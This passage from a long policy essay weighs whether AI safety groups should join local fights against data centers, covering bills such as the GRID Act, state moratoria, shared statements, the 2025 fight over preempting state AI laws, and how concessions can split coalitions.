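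The Democrats who blocked the bill wanted mandatory charges, and with an election five weeks away, they may have expected to get more by waiting. A bill can therefore fail for being too narrow. A bill that requires little also gives its supporters less reason to fight for it.

The *Guaranteeing Rate Insulation from Data Centers (GRID) Act*, S. 3852, by U.S. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, would require far more. Starting 180 days after it became law, private data centers of 20 megawatts or more would have to get all their electricity from sources separate from the public grid. Existing ones would have ten years to switch if they proved each year that they weren't raising other customers' rates. Violators would pay at least $1 million a day. Companies would also have to disclose their land purchases, utility use and agreements with governments, and use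 union-friendly contracts to build the power sources.

Hawley and Blumenthal's GRID Act would please people worried about electric bills and people angry about secrecy. Neighbors might be less happy, because a data center that can't use the grid may need its own gas plant next door. The bill's findings don't mention AI. The senators introduced a separate bill in 2025 to have the Energy Department evaluate advanced AI models, so a colleague can support one idea without the other. Separating the bills has not produced a law either. In September, the senators were still asking for a committee hearing on the GRID Act (Portuondo, Davidson and Acharya, 2026, *Senate roadblock sparks new competition over data center bills*).

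After the election, senators tried a different kind of package, one that joined opposing sides instead of allies. A bipartisan bill that reached the Senate on November 9 would make large data centers pay more for grid upgrades, and would also speed up approvals for power plants and transmission lines. Someone who wants lower electricity bills might accept faster permits for industry in exchange, but someone who wants to stop a data center would not. Mark (2026), in *Congress is trying to make data centers pay more for electricity infrastructure*, writes that some Democrats think the bill could encourage more data centers. The investment bank TD Cowen cut its estimate of the bill's chances from 40% to 25% after the election.

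### Why these bills are not a clean test

The bills differ in too many other ways to conclude from a 52–0 vote on one and 15 sponsors on the other that adding AI rules drives legislators away.

| | Moratorium Act | Ratepayer Protection Act | GRID Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect on data centers | Stops construction and upgrades | States consider making them pay for grid costs | Must leave the public grid |
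| AI rules | Yes, as conditions for lifting the halt | None | None |
| Lead sponsors | An independent and a Democrat, both on the left | A Republican and a Democrat | A Republican and a Democrat |
| Progress by December 2026 | No committee vote | Passed the House 417–3, blocked in the Senate | No committee vote by late September |

The Ratepayer Protection Act was popular at least partly because it requires so little, and many Republicans in close races wanted something to show voters. It also had the support of the committee's Republican chair. Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez had no such help from the majority, and their bill probably wouldn't have advanced in that Congress even without its AI clauses. The GRID Act, which has no AI rules and has sponsors from both parties, hasn't advanced much either, perhaps because it is so severe.

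A better comparison would keep the halt the same and vary only the AI conditions. That comparison isn't available in Congress, but two state legislatures have passed a halt without AI rules.

In spring 2026, Maine's legislature became the first in the country to pass a statewide moratorium bill. Governor Janet Mills, a Democrat, vetoed it, objecting that it made no exception for a project in the town of Jay that had local support. New York's legislature followed on June 4 with a one-year pause on large new data centers. The New York bill was a modest package that would also have required developers to get at least a third of their energy from renewable sources and put data centers in a new category for setting their water and energy charges.

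On July 14, Governor Kathy Hochul ordered a one-year pause on permits for data centers above 50 megawatts, with exemptions for hospitals, research centers and schools. Hughes (2026) reports in *Hochul puts one-year pause on large data centers in New York State* that Hochul's office wanted to act faster than negotiations over the legislature's bill would allow. Hochul left rules on power supply to a state agency and promised a bill next year to end data centers' sales tax exemptions. In effect, she split the package and put the most popular part into force first. The legislature's bill was still waiting for her signature in early September, according to Hughes (2026) in *Curbs on data centers top list of bills awaiting Hochul*.

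These cases show that a halt with no AI rules can win a majority in a state legislature, while the combined federal bill is nowhere near a majority in Congress. They are modest evidence for leaving AI rules out. But Democrats controlled both state legislatures, and a state halt doesn't bind other states such as Texas or Virginia, where many legislators want the industry. No state seems to have voted on a halt that would end only when AI rules passed, so the two versions can't be compared directly. A sympathetic legislature could test the difference by considering both in the same session.

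New York's experience is also a warning to AI safety groups. If a governor can take the pause out of a package and leave its energy rules for later, a president or congressional leader could also leave AI rules for later, since they have less to do with the pause than energy rules do.

### Signing a shared statement

A statement avoids these problems because nobody has to vote on it. Food & Water Watch's coalition began this way, with a 2025 letter to Congress from more than 230 organizations calling for a national halt. The number of organizations had more than doubled by June 2026. The letter made one demand, and groups could support it for any reason.

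The Pro-Human AI Declaration, published in March 2026, takes on the harder task of setting out a common position on AI itself. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, organized it. Its signers include labor and religious groups and people who agree on little else, such as Bannon and Susan Rice, who was President Barack Obama's national security adviser. Its five sets of principles cover keeping humans in charge, avoiding concentrated power, protecting human experience, preserving liberty, and holding AI companies accountable. One principle is that nobody should develop superintelligence until it has strong public support and scientists broadly agree that it is safe.

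These people give up very little by signing. A conservative and a union official can both endorse keeping humans in charge without agreeing on which agency should approve AI models or whether the public should own part of the companies. They don't have to spend money or defend a clause. They may be criticized for who else signed, but each can answer that they endorsed only what the statement says.

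The same vagueness limits what we can infer from a signature. Elon Musk signed the 2023 open letter that asked AI labs to pause for six months, and announced a new AI company, xAI, later that year. A bill requiring the pause would have forced him to choose between supporting it and starting the company.

The Declaration offers a residents' group little direct help, since its principles concern AI systems and the companies that make them, not where to put a data center. Signing it could also give a developer evidence that the group opposes AI in general. It may be sensible for individual members to sign if they wish, while the group keeps to its zoning case. The benefit to AI safety groups is clearer, because signers from both parties show nervous legislators that support for AI rules is bipartisan. Legislation can also quote such statements years later. The findings of S. 4214 quote the 2023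 letter at length, including its request that governments impose a moratorium if the labs wouldn't pause.

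## Deciding whether AI safety groups should join data center fights

Joining a data center fight is a bigger commitment for an AI safety group than signing a statement, because it means sending people to planning meetings, sharing a platform with residents and perhaps backing a moratorium. Campaigners who share many worries about AI companies disagree about whether that is worth doing. Some think blocking data centers gives ordinary people leverage over the industry that they can't get any other way. Others think the fights do little about dangerous AI and may make it harder to regulate.

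### Buildings as leverage

Astra Taylor, a writer and organizer, makes the best-known case for joining. Taylor and Saul Levin defended the data center movement in the Guardian against a critic who had called it a dead end. In Democracy Now!'s *Astra Taylor on AI Data Center Resistance*, Taylor argues that "you need to have leverage to have any kind of democratic control", and that people without millions of dollars or access to the president get it through protest and disruption. Taylor calls a data center a "chokepoint" because the company needs a particular piece of land, where people who live nearby can meet and refuse. Taylor hopes that enough refusals will let the Democratic Party propose much more, including AI regulation and a jobs guarantee. Jacobin's *Stop the AI Build-Out, Start the Fight* likewise calls a moratorium "the only leverage we have".

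Garimella (2026) argues in *Some thoughts on the AI data center backlash* that companies can't easily buy communities' consent to data centers. The industry has to build them to prove that AI is valuable, but communities want to see the value first, and they treat a bigger cash offer as a warning sign.

Residents can't always block a data center, however. Officials in Saline Township, Michigan, a town of 3,000, voted to reject one backed by OpenAI and Oracle, but the developers sued and forced a settlement that let the project go ahead. Schneier and Sanders (2026) use this case in *The Fight Against AI Data Centers Is Important* to argue that opponents mostly defeat speculative, early-stage proposals that might never have been built anyway, while well-funded projects survive. If they are right, the count of canceled projects overstates how much data center capacity residents have kept from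 AI companies.

The weakest part of Taylor's argument is the step from refusing a data center to winning rules for AI. Taylor gives no example of a company that accepted limits on its models in return for a permit, and a township would have no way to enforce such limits.

Pressure on politicians is easier to see. Krueger (2026), in *The midterms weren't really about data centers*, notes that Governor Greg Abbott of Texas, who had announced a moratorium in August, lost in November to Gina Hinojosa, who had campaigned on an immediate one. Kelly Ayotte, the Republican governor of New Hampshire, adopted the same demand and won. Democrats did well nationally, so data centers may not have decided the Texas race. Ayotte's win in a bad year for Republicans is slightly better evidence that the demand helped. Either way, the politicians were competing over data centers, and it would take another campaign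 to make them compete over AI models.

### Joining but asking for more

The security expert Bruce Schneier and his co-author Nathan Sanders (not the senator) support the local fights but call them a starting point. They suspect that AI companies may be happy to argue about buildings, because they can win the sites that matter most and live with losing many others. Meanwhile, fewer people argue about how AI should be used in medicine, law or schools. The boom may also pass if smaller models start running on people's own phones and computers. Companies would then need fewer data centers, and opponents would have less leverage. Schneier and Sanders want state regulation of AI, a tax on AI computation, and publicly controlled alternatives to the companies' models.

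This invitation is awkward for AI safety groups because Schneier and Sanders regard much of the debate about catastrophic risk as marketing. Political groups linked to Anthropic and OpenAI spent millions on opposite sides of "AI safety" in a New York primary, and Schneier and Sanders argue that both companies profit from the idea that their products are extraordinarily powerful. They want organizers to drop superintelligence as an issue and campaign against concentrated wealth. But a company can profit from a true warning, so its motives don't show whether the risk is real. A safety group that joined on these terms would help broaden the campaign in a way that excludes its own main concern.

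Huq tries to connect complaints about water, bills and jobs by tracing them all to one business strategy. In Huq's account, a few companies have borrowed heavily to build computing power, and they can repay the money only by selling an enormous amount of AI, most likely to replace white-collar workers. If that works, income will move from workers to the owners of capital, whom most democracies tax more lightly, so governments will have less money to help the people who lose their jobs. If it fails, the companies will probably ask for a bailout like the one in 2008–09.

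Huq concedes that voters probably have only a weak sense of this. A campaign would therefore have to teach residents a new explanation for their complaint, which is much harder than finding people who already agree. Huq also thinks federal action is blocked for now and proposes state and local measures as steps toward national rules.

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, argues for going beyond local action because developers can move their projects elsewhere. Its *Enact a Federal Moratorium on New Data Centers* cites a project that met opposition in Memphis and moved across the state line, and calls for a federal moratorium until protections are in place. Its *AI Regulation* presents rules for data centers and rules for AI as parts of the same task.

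Krueger, an AI researcher who helped organize the San Francisco protest in March, thinks even a national moratorium on data centers would not be enough. Krueger wants an indefinite international halt to AI development, enforced through controls on chips. Factories would stop making chips that can train AI models and make "inference-only" chips instead, which can only run approved models. These chips would be useless for developing more powerful AI even if they were stolen or smuggled. Krueger and 26 colleagues estimate governments could find and control more than 99.9% of existing chips.

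At least one large data center group has moved toward this kind of demand. Food & Water Watch's letter to Congress focused on local harms and the climate, but on November 13, 2026, Schlosberg and Jones (2026) wrote on the group's website, in *It's Time to Slam the Brakes on Advanced AI*, that companies such as Anthropic threaten the economy, democracy and the planet. That is encouraging for people who want AI safety groups to join, but it doesn't show whether the group's members agree with its staff.

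### The worry that harm moves elsewhere

Taylor and Levin were answering criticism from Holly Buck, who teaches environment and sustainability at the University at Buffalo. In Jacobin's *Democratic Governance of AI Is the Real Solution* (2026), Buck argues that a moratorium is a "terrible idea" and a strategic blunder for the left. Supporters want to stop wealth from concentrating, but Buck expects a moratorium to concentrate it further. Industries that meet resistance tend to move their pollution to places with weaker governments and cheaper labor. Buck would regulate AI as a public utility instead.

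There is good evidence that projects move, including abroad. In May 2025 OpenAI announced a gigawatt data center in the United Arab Emirates, although nobody has shown that local opposition in the United States was the reason. A moratorium could also concentrate wealth, because a shortage of data centers would make existing ones more valuable to their owners.

Taylor replies that Buck's plan also needs leverage, because no company will agree to become a public utility just because someone makes a good argument. Taylor also questions whether AI belongs in every school and workplace. Both points are reasonable, but neither addresses where the data centers would go. A federal moratorium would keep them from moving elsewhere in the United States, but they could still move abroad. For an AI safety group, that may be the more serious problem, because it could put powerful computers beyond the reach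 of any American safety law.

### Andy Masley's doubts

Andy Masley is very worried about advanced AI and is also known for correcting exaggerated claims about its environmental effects. People often ask why Masley doesn't go along with the anger at data centers for the sake of AI safety. Masley thinks, with a lot of uncertainty, that the backlash is somewhere between neutral and somewhat harmful for AI safety.

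Masley starts from the view that most opponents object to the buildings themselves. When Heatmap let people explain their opposition in their own words, very few mentioned anything like the concerns of AI safety groups, and Gallup got similar answers. By contrast, Brookings' *Data center backlash signals a fight over AI power* (2026) describes land-use fights as a proxy for wider anxiety about AI's effect on jobs and daily life. *The earthly limits of data centre resistance* says that communities are beginning to think about what the data centers are for, and mentions Ypsilanti Township, where the planned building would serve a nuclear weapons laboratory.

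Krueger goes further and argues that voters want a pause on AI itself. The polls Krueger cites show wide support, with 70% of Democrats in favor of American companies pausing on their own until Congress acts. But someone can favor a pause when a pollster asks and still vote against a data center because of the noise. Masley is probably right about why most people oppose data centers. As Masley says, that doesn't mean they would make bad allies, but a safety group should expect to spend time persuading them.

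Masley also worries that exaggerated environmental claims make people think AI is useless. It is hard to believe both that a chatbot's answer is a ridiculous waste of energy and that the chatbot is dangerously capable. This may be true of some people, but many others seem to be hostile to data centers and still take AI's abilities seriously. In Verasight's poll, 44% said they would consider AI taking people's jobs when judging a local data center, which suggests they don't think AI is useless.

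### How much a ban would slow AI

If local bans slowed the development of dangerous AI, safety groups might have reason to join the fights regardless of what the neighbors believed. Masley thinks the effect is tiny. Data centers for training mostly need power and empty land, and when one county refuses, others usually compete for the project, so companies rarely fight the refusal. The most advanced models are trained at perhaps a dozen sites, and Masley knows of no local campaign that has blocked one. Bans mostly affect the computers that run finished models for customers, so AI would become slower and more expensive to use while the most powerful models kept improving.

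Masley cites an estimate by the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan that a one-year ban in one state would delay AI progress by about 5 to 10 hours, or at most roughly a thousandth of a year. The estimate is generous because it assumes that companies build none of the blocked data centers elsewhere.

The estimate may also be a problem for people who want a national halt. If all 50 states had a one-year ban and the delays added up, the total would be 250 to 500 hours, or about 10 to 21 days. This calculation is crude, because Texas and Virginia matter far more than most states and a multi-year halt could have an effect that grows over time. But it suggests that a short national moratorium might cause a delay of weeks, not years. Masley says the main way he could be wrong is if the backlash led to a national moratorium with strict export controls, which might be good policy.

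This doesn't refute Taylor's argument, which doesn't depend on delay. A strike can win a contract even if the factory makes up the lost production a month later. But a strike works by costing the employer money, and Masley takes the companies' small spending against the backlash as a sign that they aren't very worried. Taylor, however, quotes Senator Sanders's estimate that the AI sector had put $400 million into the 2026 elections. Both claims can be true if most of that money went toward fighting AI laws, which would mean the companies worry more about those laws than about losing sites. Neither source breaks the spending down.

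Bans can also make dangerous training harder to find. Masley considers it lucky that advanced models need a few enormous sites that give off a lot of heat. Grove City's vote and New York's pause apply only above a certain size, so a company could avoid both by spreading its computers across smaller buildings. Training might be difficult to split up this way, but where companies managed it, inspectors would have a harder job.

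### Who gets the credit

Masley fears that voters would see a candidate who wants to ban data centers as tougher on AI than one who wants strict rules for AI models. A politician who backed a moratorium could then claim to have dealt with AI, and later proposals for safety testing would seem unnecessary. Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* makes the related argument that a pause works only if officials use the time to collect data, improve transparency and bring the sides together.

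So far, the most committed politicians have asked for both data center limits and broader AI regulation. Sanders introduced a data center moratorium in March. In September, he and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligence and temporarily pause advanced AI development. Representative Yassamin Ansari wants Democrats to begin the new Congress by pausing advanced AI, regulating the industry and banning superintelligence.

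But these politicians already care a lot about AI, and Masley's concern is about the ones who don't. A governor like Ayotte, who adopted a moratorium during a difficult campaign, would be a better test. If several such politicians refuse to support rules for AI models in 2027 because they have already acted on data centers, Masley will look right. For now, his concern is a plausible guess with little evidence either way.

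### Repeating claims that are wrong

Masley's last argument is that if AI safety groups repeat water claims they know are wrong, people have a reason to doubt the groups' other claims, including the extraordinary one that machines could kill everyone or take control of society. Exaggeration also attracts members who don't check claims and puts off people who do. Masley knows of no AI safety group that spreads false water claims, so the argument is a warning about what joining data center fights could lead to.

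AI safety groups that join these fights would be tempted to talk about water, since almost two-thirds of the speakers in Howell did, according to Understanding AI. Electricity bills are a somewhat safer subject than water but still disputed. Garimella, who has studied data centers for almost a year, writes that they did not raise bills through 2024 and lowered them in some places, while Understanding AI says that customers sometimes pay for the grid upgrades. Noise, farmland and secret agreements are much safer subjects, because residents can judge them for themselves.

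*Sanders's data center moratorium is risky strategy for AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, adds a political objection to the argument about trust. It opposes linking AI safety with arguments that are "both wrong and very partisan". Opponents of regulation could point to the Sanders bill as proof that AI safety is left-wing environmentalism in disguise, and later proposals to control powerful computers would have to overcome that reputation.

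Another post there, *Why not take the AI fight to the ground*, takes the other side. Its writer doesn't think a moratorium is good policy but could tolerate "bits and pieces" of one in exchange for a stake in a stronger movement against AI companies. It also argues that safety advocates will struggle to persuade people to support technical regulation while telling them that data centers are fine.

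These positions are closer than they look, because Masley doesn't want to shun anyone. A safety group can attend a hearing, support the residents' complaints about secrecy and noise, and answer honestly when asked about water. But the residents might reasonably prefer a partner who stays quiet about water to one who corrects their main argument.

### What happened when groups tried it

The alliances of 2026 had trouble even without a disagreement about water. Brian Merchant told Understanding AI that many people in the labor movement see AI as the latest form of automation and surveillance. Unions had won limits on AI in some contracts, as Hollywood's actors and writers did in 2023, but had no agreed national demand. Asked what the head of the AFL-CIO, the largest American union federation, would want from AI policy, Merchant said, "I don't think there would be a clear answer." Sanders's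 talk of human survival annoyed some on the labor left, but a safety group that avoided the subject would still have had no single labor demand to support.

Phil Hazelden, the programmer put off by the joint protest in London on February 28, thought most of the speeches were "frankly dumb". Hazelden was willing to work with people who disagreed on other things, but complained that the left-leaning partner didn't seem to be cooperating on the concern they shared. This is likely when a protest has two organizers and no single demand, because each speaker can talk about whatever they like.

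The organizers of "Stop the AI Race", a protest in San Francisco on March 21, made one demand, that each AI company commit to pausing if all the others did. The lead organizer, Michaël Trazzi, had already spent two and a half weeks on a hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's office over a similar demand. Four months after the strike, a journalist asked the company's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, whether he would support a pause that every other company joined, and he answered, "I think so." Trazzi told Understanding AI, "We didn't try to have the largest anti-AI protest possible." The organizers wanted a demand that employees of the AI companies could support.

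About 200 people came, which is a small crowd but more than the roughly 25 at earlier AI safety protests in the US. Some speakers were more concerned about chatbots encouraging teenagers to kill themselves, so people could support one narrow demand for different reasons. The demand doesn't explain all of the increase, because AI was in the news much more than before and a famous author on the subject was speaking.

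Elections have divided the two camps too. In a North Carolina primary in March, a political fund led by the AI safety advocate Brad Carson helped Representative Valerie Foushee narrowly defeat Nida Allam, whom Sanders had endorsed. In San Francisco, Scott Wiener, who wrote the AI safety bill SB 1047, ran for Congress against a former chief of staff to Ocasio-Cortez. Groups can cooperate on a bill while opposing each other in a primary, but the opposition makes cooperation harder.

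A few protesters have also damaged property. Some threw acid-filled balloons at a data center under construction in Amsterdam, and others vandalized Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal, leaving the words "BURN THE DATA CENTERS". Luccioni and LaCroix (2026), in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?*, use such cases to show how unclear the target of the protests has become. Posters at protests against AI show killer robots, surveillance cameras and figures for how much water chatbots use.

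### When partners mean different things by the same word

In *Consciousness as a conflationary alliance term* (2023), the AI researcher Andrew Critch calls a group that holds together this way a "conflationary alliance", one that forms around a word whose meanings its members have confused. Over about ten years, Critch asked some thirty people, mostly academics, what they meant by "consciousness". Some meant the ability to examine their own thoughts, others the feeling of being awake, and others pleasure and pain. More than 80% seemed surprised by other people's answers, yet nearly all agreed that consciousness was valuable.

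Such an alliance grows because each extra meaning of the word brings in the people who care about that meaning, and a precise definition would split them up again. Members therefore tend to resist definitions, sometimes deliberately and sometimes out of habit. Critch conducted the interviews informally and reported them from memory, but the pattern is easy to recognize. Critch also lists "safety" as a word that people may be using in this way.

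"Pause" is another candidate. The people who called for one in 2026 had quite different things in mind:

| Who wants a pause | What would stop | What could continue |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbors of a site | Construction there | AI training and use everywhere else |
| Supporters of a national data center moratorium | Construction of new data centers | Training on existing computers |
| The San Francisco protesters | AI development, if all the companies agree | Construction of data centers |
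| Krueger | Production of chips that can train AI | Running approved models, which still takes data centers |

The neighbors and Krueger could rally behind the same slogan, but a law that satisfies one might not satisfy the other. Krueger's pause could leave Howell with its data center, because inference-only chips still need buildings, electricity and cooling. A construction moratorium would let companies keep training more powerful models on the computers they already have.

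Coalition partners don't have to agree on their reasons while they are only trying to block a project. Disagreements begin when someone drafts a law, because the text has to specify what must stop, for whom and until when. A law can define its own terms, for example by covering only models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. Luccioni and LaCroix therefore go too far in arguing that laws on "AI" are bound to fail because the word doesn't refer to one kind of technology. But each definition leaves out some partners' concerns, and they may find this out only when the bill is close to passing and the campaign most needs them.

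Coalition partners can want the same law for different reasons. The disability groups behind the Americans with Disabilities Act had very different needs, but they had agreed on the same sentence of the bill. An AI safety group can check for such agreement before joining a data center campaign by describing two outcomes to its prospective partners. In one, the town blocks the data center and AI companies carry on as before. In the other, Congress requires safety tests and the data center is built. If the partners would welcome only the first and the safety group only the second, they can still work together on the next hearing, but they shouldn't expect to write a law together.

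## Keeping partners when opponents offer concessions

Partners who want different things are easy to separate. If a developer moves its data center to the next county, the neighbors have what they wanted and may stop coming to meetings, while the AI safety group that joined them has gained nothing. Opponents can also separate partners on purpose by offering one of them a concession to get it to leave the coalition or stop fighting.

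### When a partner has reason to leave

Suppose a group of neighbors values stopping a data center at 100 points and thinks the coalition has a 40% chance of doing it. Staying is then worth 40 points to them on average. The developer offers to pay for grid upgrades and build farther from their houses. They would value that at 60 points, but they see only a 50% chance that the developer will keep its word, so the offer is worth 30 and they stay. If the developer signs a contract that a court would enforce, and their trust rises to 90%, the offer is worth 54 and they have reason to leave. The general condition for leaving is:

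*r* × *c* > *q* × *v*

Here *c* is the value of the concession to the partner, and *r* is the chance that the partner gets it. *v* is the value of the partner's full demand, and *q* is the chance that the coalition wins it.

One departure can cause another. If a different group leaves first and the coalition's chance of success falls from 40% to 25%, staying is worth only 25 points to the neighbors, less than even the doubtful promise. A developer might therefore pay a lot to get the first partner to leave.

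The formula leaves out loyalty and the fear of being the next group abandoned. In 1990 that fear helped keep the disability groups together when most of them could have secured their own protections by dropping workers with HIV.

### The 2025 attempt to block state AI laws

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that included a ten-year ban on enforcing state and local laws regulating AI. Supporters argued that companies could not follow fifty sets of rules. The ban threatened groups that had little to do with each other. Child safety groups wanted states to be able to regulate chatbots. Musicians had won a 2024 Tennessee law against AI copies of a singer's voice. State officials stood to lose some power, and 40 attorneys general from both parties and 17 Republican governors wrote to Congress to object. Populists on the right, including Steve Bannon and Senator Josh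 Hawley, saw the ban as a favor to big technology companies.

Republicans held 53 Senate seats, and the budget bill needed only a simple majority, so four Republicans voting with all the Democrats could remove the ban. Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, whose state is the center of the country music business, was likely to be one of them. On June 29 she announced a deal with Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican leading the push for the ban in the Senate. Cruz had already softened the ban by making it a condition for states that wanted a share of a new $500 million fund. The deal cut the ban from ten years to five and exempted state laws on children's online safety and on the use of a person's name, voice or likeness.

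The deal offered the child safety groups and the musicians roughly what they had asked for, but it lasted about a day. The exemptions applied only to laws that did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems, and critics pointed out that a company could claim almost any law affecting it imposed such a burden. Child safety groups rejected the wording, as did Bannon and his allies. Blackburn withdrew her support on June 30, saying the wording didn't work for the people who most needed protection. Early the next morning the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voting to keep it.

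The exemptions were valuable but unlikely to survive a lawsuit, so *c* was high and *r* was low in the formula. An exemption more likely to hold up in court might have kept Blackburn behind the deal. The governors and populists would still have opposed the deal, since it gave them little beyond a shorter ban, but the opponents would have had one fewer Republican vote.

A handful of Republicans were willing to break with their party, which was enough to defeat the ban on state AI laws. The 99–1 vote to remove it greatly overstates how many senators cared about those laws. Cruz himself voted to remove the ban. Once the deal had collapsed, senators had no reason to go on record for a losing provision that child safety groups opposed.

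### What later attempts offered

Supporters of preemption tried again within months, and their offers got better.

| Attempt | What it offered opponents | Result |
|---|---|---|
| House budget bill, May 2025 | Little | Passed the House |
| Blackburn–Cruz deal, June 2025 | A shorter ban, with conditional exemptions for child safety and likeness laws | Collapsed; the Senate removed the ban |
| Annual defense bill, late 2025 | No agreed text | Negotiators left preemption out |
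| Executive order, December 2025 | A promise to spare child safety laws and most state rules on data center infrastructure | Took effect, but cannot repeal state laws |
| White House framework, March 2026 | Protections for children, creators, household electricity bills and local zoning | A recommendation to Congress |

The executive order told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband money from states that had them. It also asked for a draft federal law that would preempt state AI rules but leave data center infrastructure to the states, except for "generally applicable permitting reforms". AI Now Institute's *Fight Federal Preemption to Preserve Local and State Authority over AI Regulation* treats that exception as a threat to local control over data centers, and argues that the federal government was targeting state AI laws and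 local data center rules at the same time.

The more careful framework of March 2026 proposed that Congress stop states from regulating how companies develop AI. In return, it offered protections for children, a federal rule against unauthorized digital copies of people's voices and likenesses, and a guarantee that households would not pay more for electricity because of new data centers. States would also keep their zoning power over AI infrastructure. Almost every group that had fought the 2025 ban could find something they wanted in the framework, but AI safety groups could find much less, since it opposed creating a new federal body to regulate AI.

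By the end of 2025 Blackburn had also moved and was promoting her own federal AI rulebook, which would protect children and creators and replace some state laws. In June she had objected to the terms for replacing state laws, not to replacing them.

States were still writing AI laws in autumn 2026. The AFL-CIO was pressing them to limit AI monitoring of workers and to require human oversight of health care decisions (Bomey 2026, *Why unions are split over AI as data centers take off*).

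### A shared threat and a shared program

The groups that defeated the 2025 ban could do so without agreeing on an AI law. A musician who cared only about voice copying and an attorney general who wanted to sue chatbot companies both preferred the existing situation to the ban. To pass a law together, they would have had to prefer the same text to the existing situation, and they could have disagreed over any clause. It is also easier to block a bill in Congress than to pass one, because a bill has to survive committees and both chambers, while its opponents need to win only once.

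A shared threat probably does unite people more easily, but the 2025 ban is thin evidence for this because it had other weaknesses. Its supporters had put it in a huge budget bill, its critics could easily explain it, and technology companies were unpopular. A coalition united by a threat also only protects what its members already have. Children were no safer from chatbots on July 2 than in April, and the members had no joint plan for what to do next.

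Most local campaigns against data centers are also defensive, which helps explain how the crowd in Howell could be so varied. Neighbors and an AI safety group could together oppose a federal law that overrode both zoning and state AI rules, without settling whether they want a pause in AI development. But the March framework would remove the neighbors' reason to care, because they would keep their zoning board and get a promise about their bills. Campaigners should therefore check what a preemption proposal exempts before building an alliance against it.

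### The Ratepayer Protection Pledge

A weaker form of the promise about bills already existed. On March 4, 2026, several large data center developers signed the legally non-binding Ratepayer Protection Pledge at the White House, committing to cover the full cost of the new power generation they need. The Substack article *How to Rebrand Data Centers* describes this kind of protection as good policy that is also meant to soften local resistance.

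Rainey Center's *Data Centers* (2026) reports a May poll of 1,010 registered voters about the pledge. The Rainey Center, a policy group, argues in favor of data centers, but not all of its results are comfortable for the industry:

| Question | Result |
|---|---|
| Support or oppose the pledge | 56% support, 14% oppose |
| Support among Republicans, independents and Democrats | 65%, 55% and 46% |
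| Had heard that companies signed it | 9% |
| Think the voluntary pledge is enough | 15% |
| Want Congress to make it binding | 61% |

The first question described the pledge as "requiring" companies to build their own power plants and credited it to Trump. Voters learned only in a later question that the pledge was voluntary. The 56% therefore measures support for a stronger commitment than the one the companies had signed.

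The pledge had done very little to reduce opposition by May. In Heatmap's polls, opposition to a nearby data center rose sharply between February and May, although the companies signed the pledge in between. People who haven't heard of the pledge can't respond to it, and those who have seem to want a law.

A better known and binding pledge could do more. *People against data centers are really opposed to a 'bad bargain'* (Fernandez, 2026) describes a survey in which three-quarters of respondents said they would be more supportive if developers offset utility costs instead of raising them. But someone can become more supportive and still be opposed. Third Way found that only 43% favored a data center even when it reimbursed the community for water and electricity, and that people did not trust technology companies or the government to protect their interests.

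Electricity bills may matter most to people who don't already oppose data centers. *What do people know about data centers?* (Plautz and Marshall, 2026) describes a January 2026 Politico poll that asked people open to a local data center how much more they would pay for electricity. Support halved if their monthly bill would rise by $10, and at $25 almost half opposed the project. A credible pledge to keep bills from rising could stop these people from joining the opposition. It would do less to win over opponents who mainly care about quality of life, which mattered more than electricity prices in the Harvard-MIT poll.

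AI rules can also serve as a concession. The AI Policy Institute's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Falls When AI Safety Guardrails are Attached* reports a June 2026 poll of 1,007 likely voters. Asked about a local data center with no rules specific to AI, 57% wanted to keep it out and 21% would allow it. With safety rules attached, opposition fell to 38% and a majority was in favor. The institute campaigns for AI regulation, and telling respondents that the data center had no safety rules probably made it sound worse than a neutral question would have.

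If the result is even partly right, some opponents do care about AI rules, as campaigners who want to widen the fight hope, but they would accept the data center once the rules were in place. An AI safety group might do the same. If a company offered to support safety testing in return for an end to the moratorium campaign, the safety group would have the strongest reason to leave the alliance, and the neighbors would lose its support.

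### What it would cost to win over a town

Developers also make offers to whole communities. In August 2026 Meta announced a $1 billion fund for teachers, police and fire departments in places where it has or plans data centers, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*. The fund is small compared with what people say they want. The University of Virginia's National Security Institute calculated that paying the median price from its survey, a $10,000 rebate, to every resident of a median-sized county would cost $240 million, so Meta's whole fund would cover about four counties.

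The price also rises with income. The median was $10,000 for people in households earning under $75,000, $25,000 for those between $75,000 and $150,000, and $50,000 above that. A company that wanted to buy consent cheaply would go to poorer places. Those places are also almost entirely missing from Gutierrez's list of successful opposition campaigns, though the study cannot show whether money was a factor.

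The National Security Institute also tested offers other than cash, in a further experiment on which kinds of local investment people would prefer. It randomly assigned people to four conditions and asked their opinion before and after. This design lets researchers count how many opponents an investment wins over, which they could not do by asking people to rank a list.

The institute's study, *The Data Center Backlash is Not About Data Centers* (Cole, 2026), compares data centers with warehouses, nuclear plants and landfills, and its results suggest why local investment might matter. The willingness of its 809 participants to accept a facility within ten miles of home depended heavily on whether they expected it to benefit their town, and they expected the least benefit from data centers. Data centers were also the only facility whose expected benefits grew with distance, from lowest in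 the neighborhood to highest for the country as a whole. A third of the people asked about a warehouse mentioned jobs without prompting, always favorably. Only 15% of those asked about a data center did so, and one in five of their comments about jobs was skeptical.

So a developer that brought real local benefits would address a cause of the opposition. But people also rated data center developers as the most opportunistic of the four kinds of builder, meaning the most willing to break promises or hurt a community to get ahead. That lowers *r*, the probability people assign to a promise being kept. Making the promise enforceable would get around this. In the Rainey Center poll, 66% supported requiring developers to sign a community benefits agreement, a contract covering things like local hiring and payments, before construction begins. Such a rule would protect residents but also make it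 easier for a company to divide a coalition.

Campaigners can't stop neighbors from taking a good offer, and shouldn't necessarily want to. If a contract solves the problem that brought people to the meeting, refusing it for the sake of an AI law is a lot to ask. Partners can agree in advance to show each other any offer before accepting it. This takes little effort, and in 2025 other groups found the loophole in Blackburn's exemptions after a single day of reading. Partners can also ask a group that settles to keep testifying about secrecy or noise on behalf of the next town.

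### The companies and the building unions

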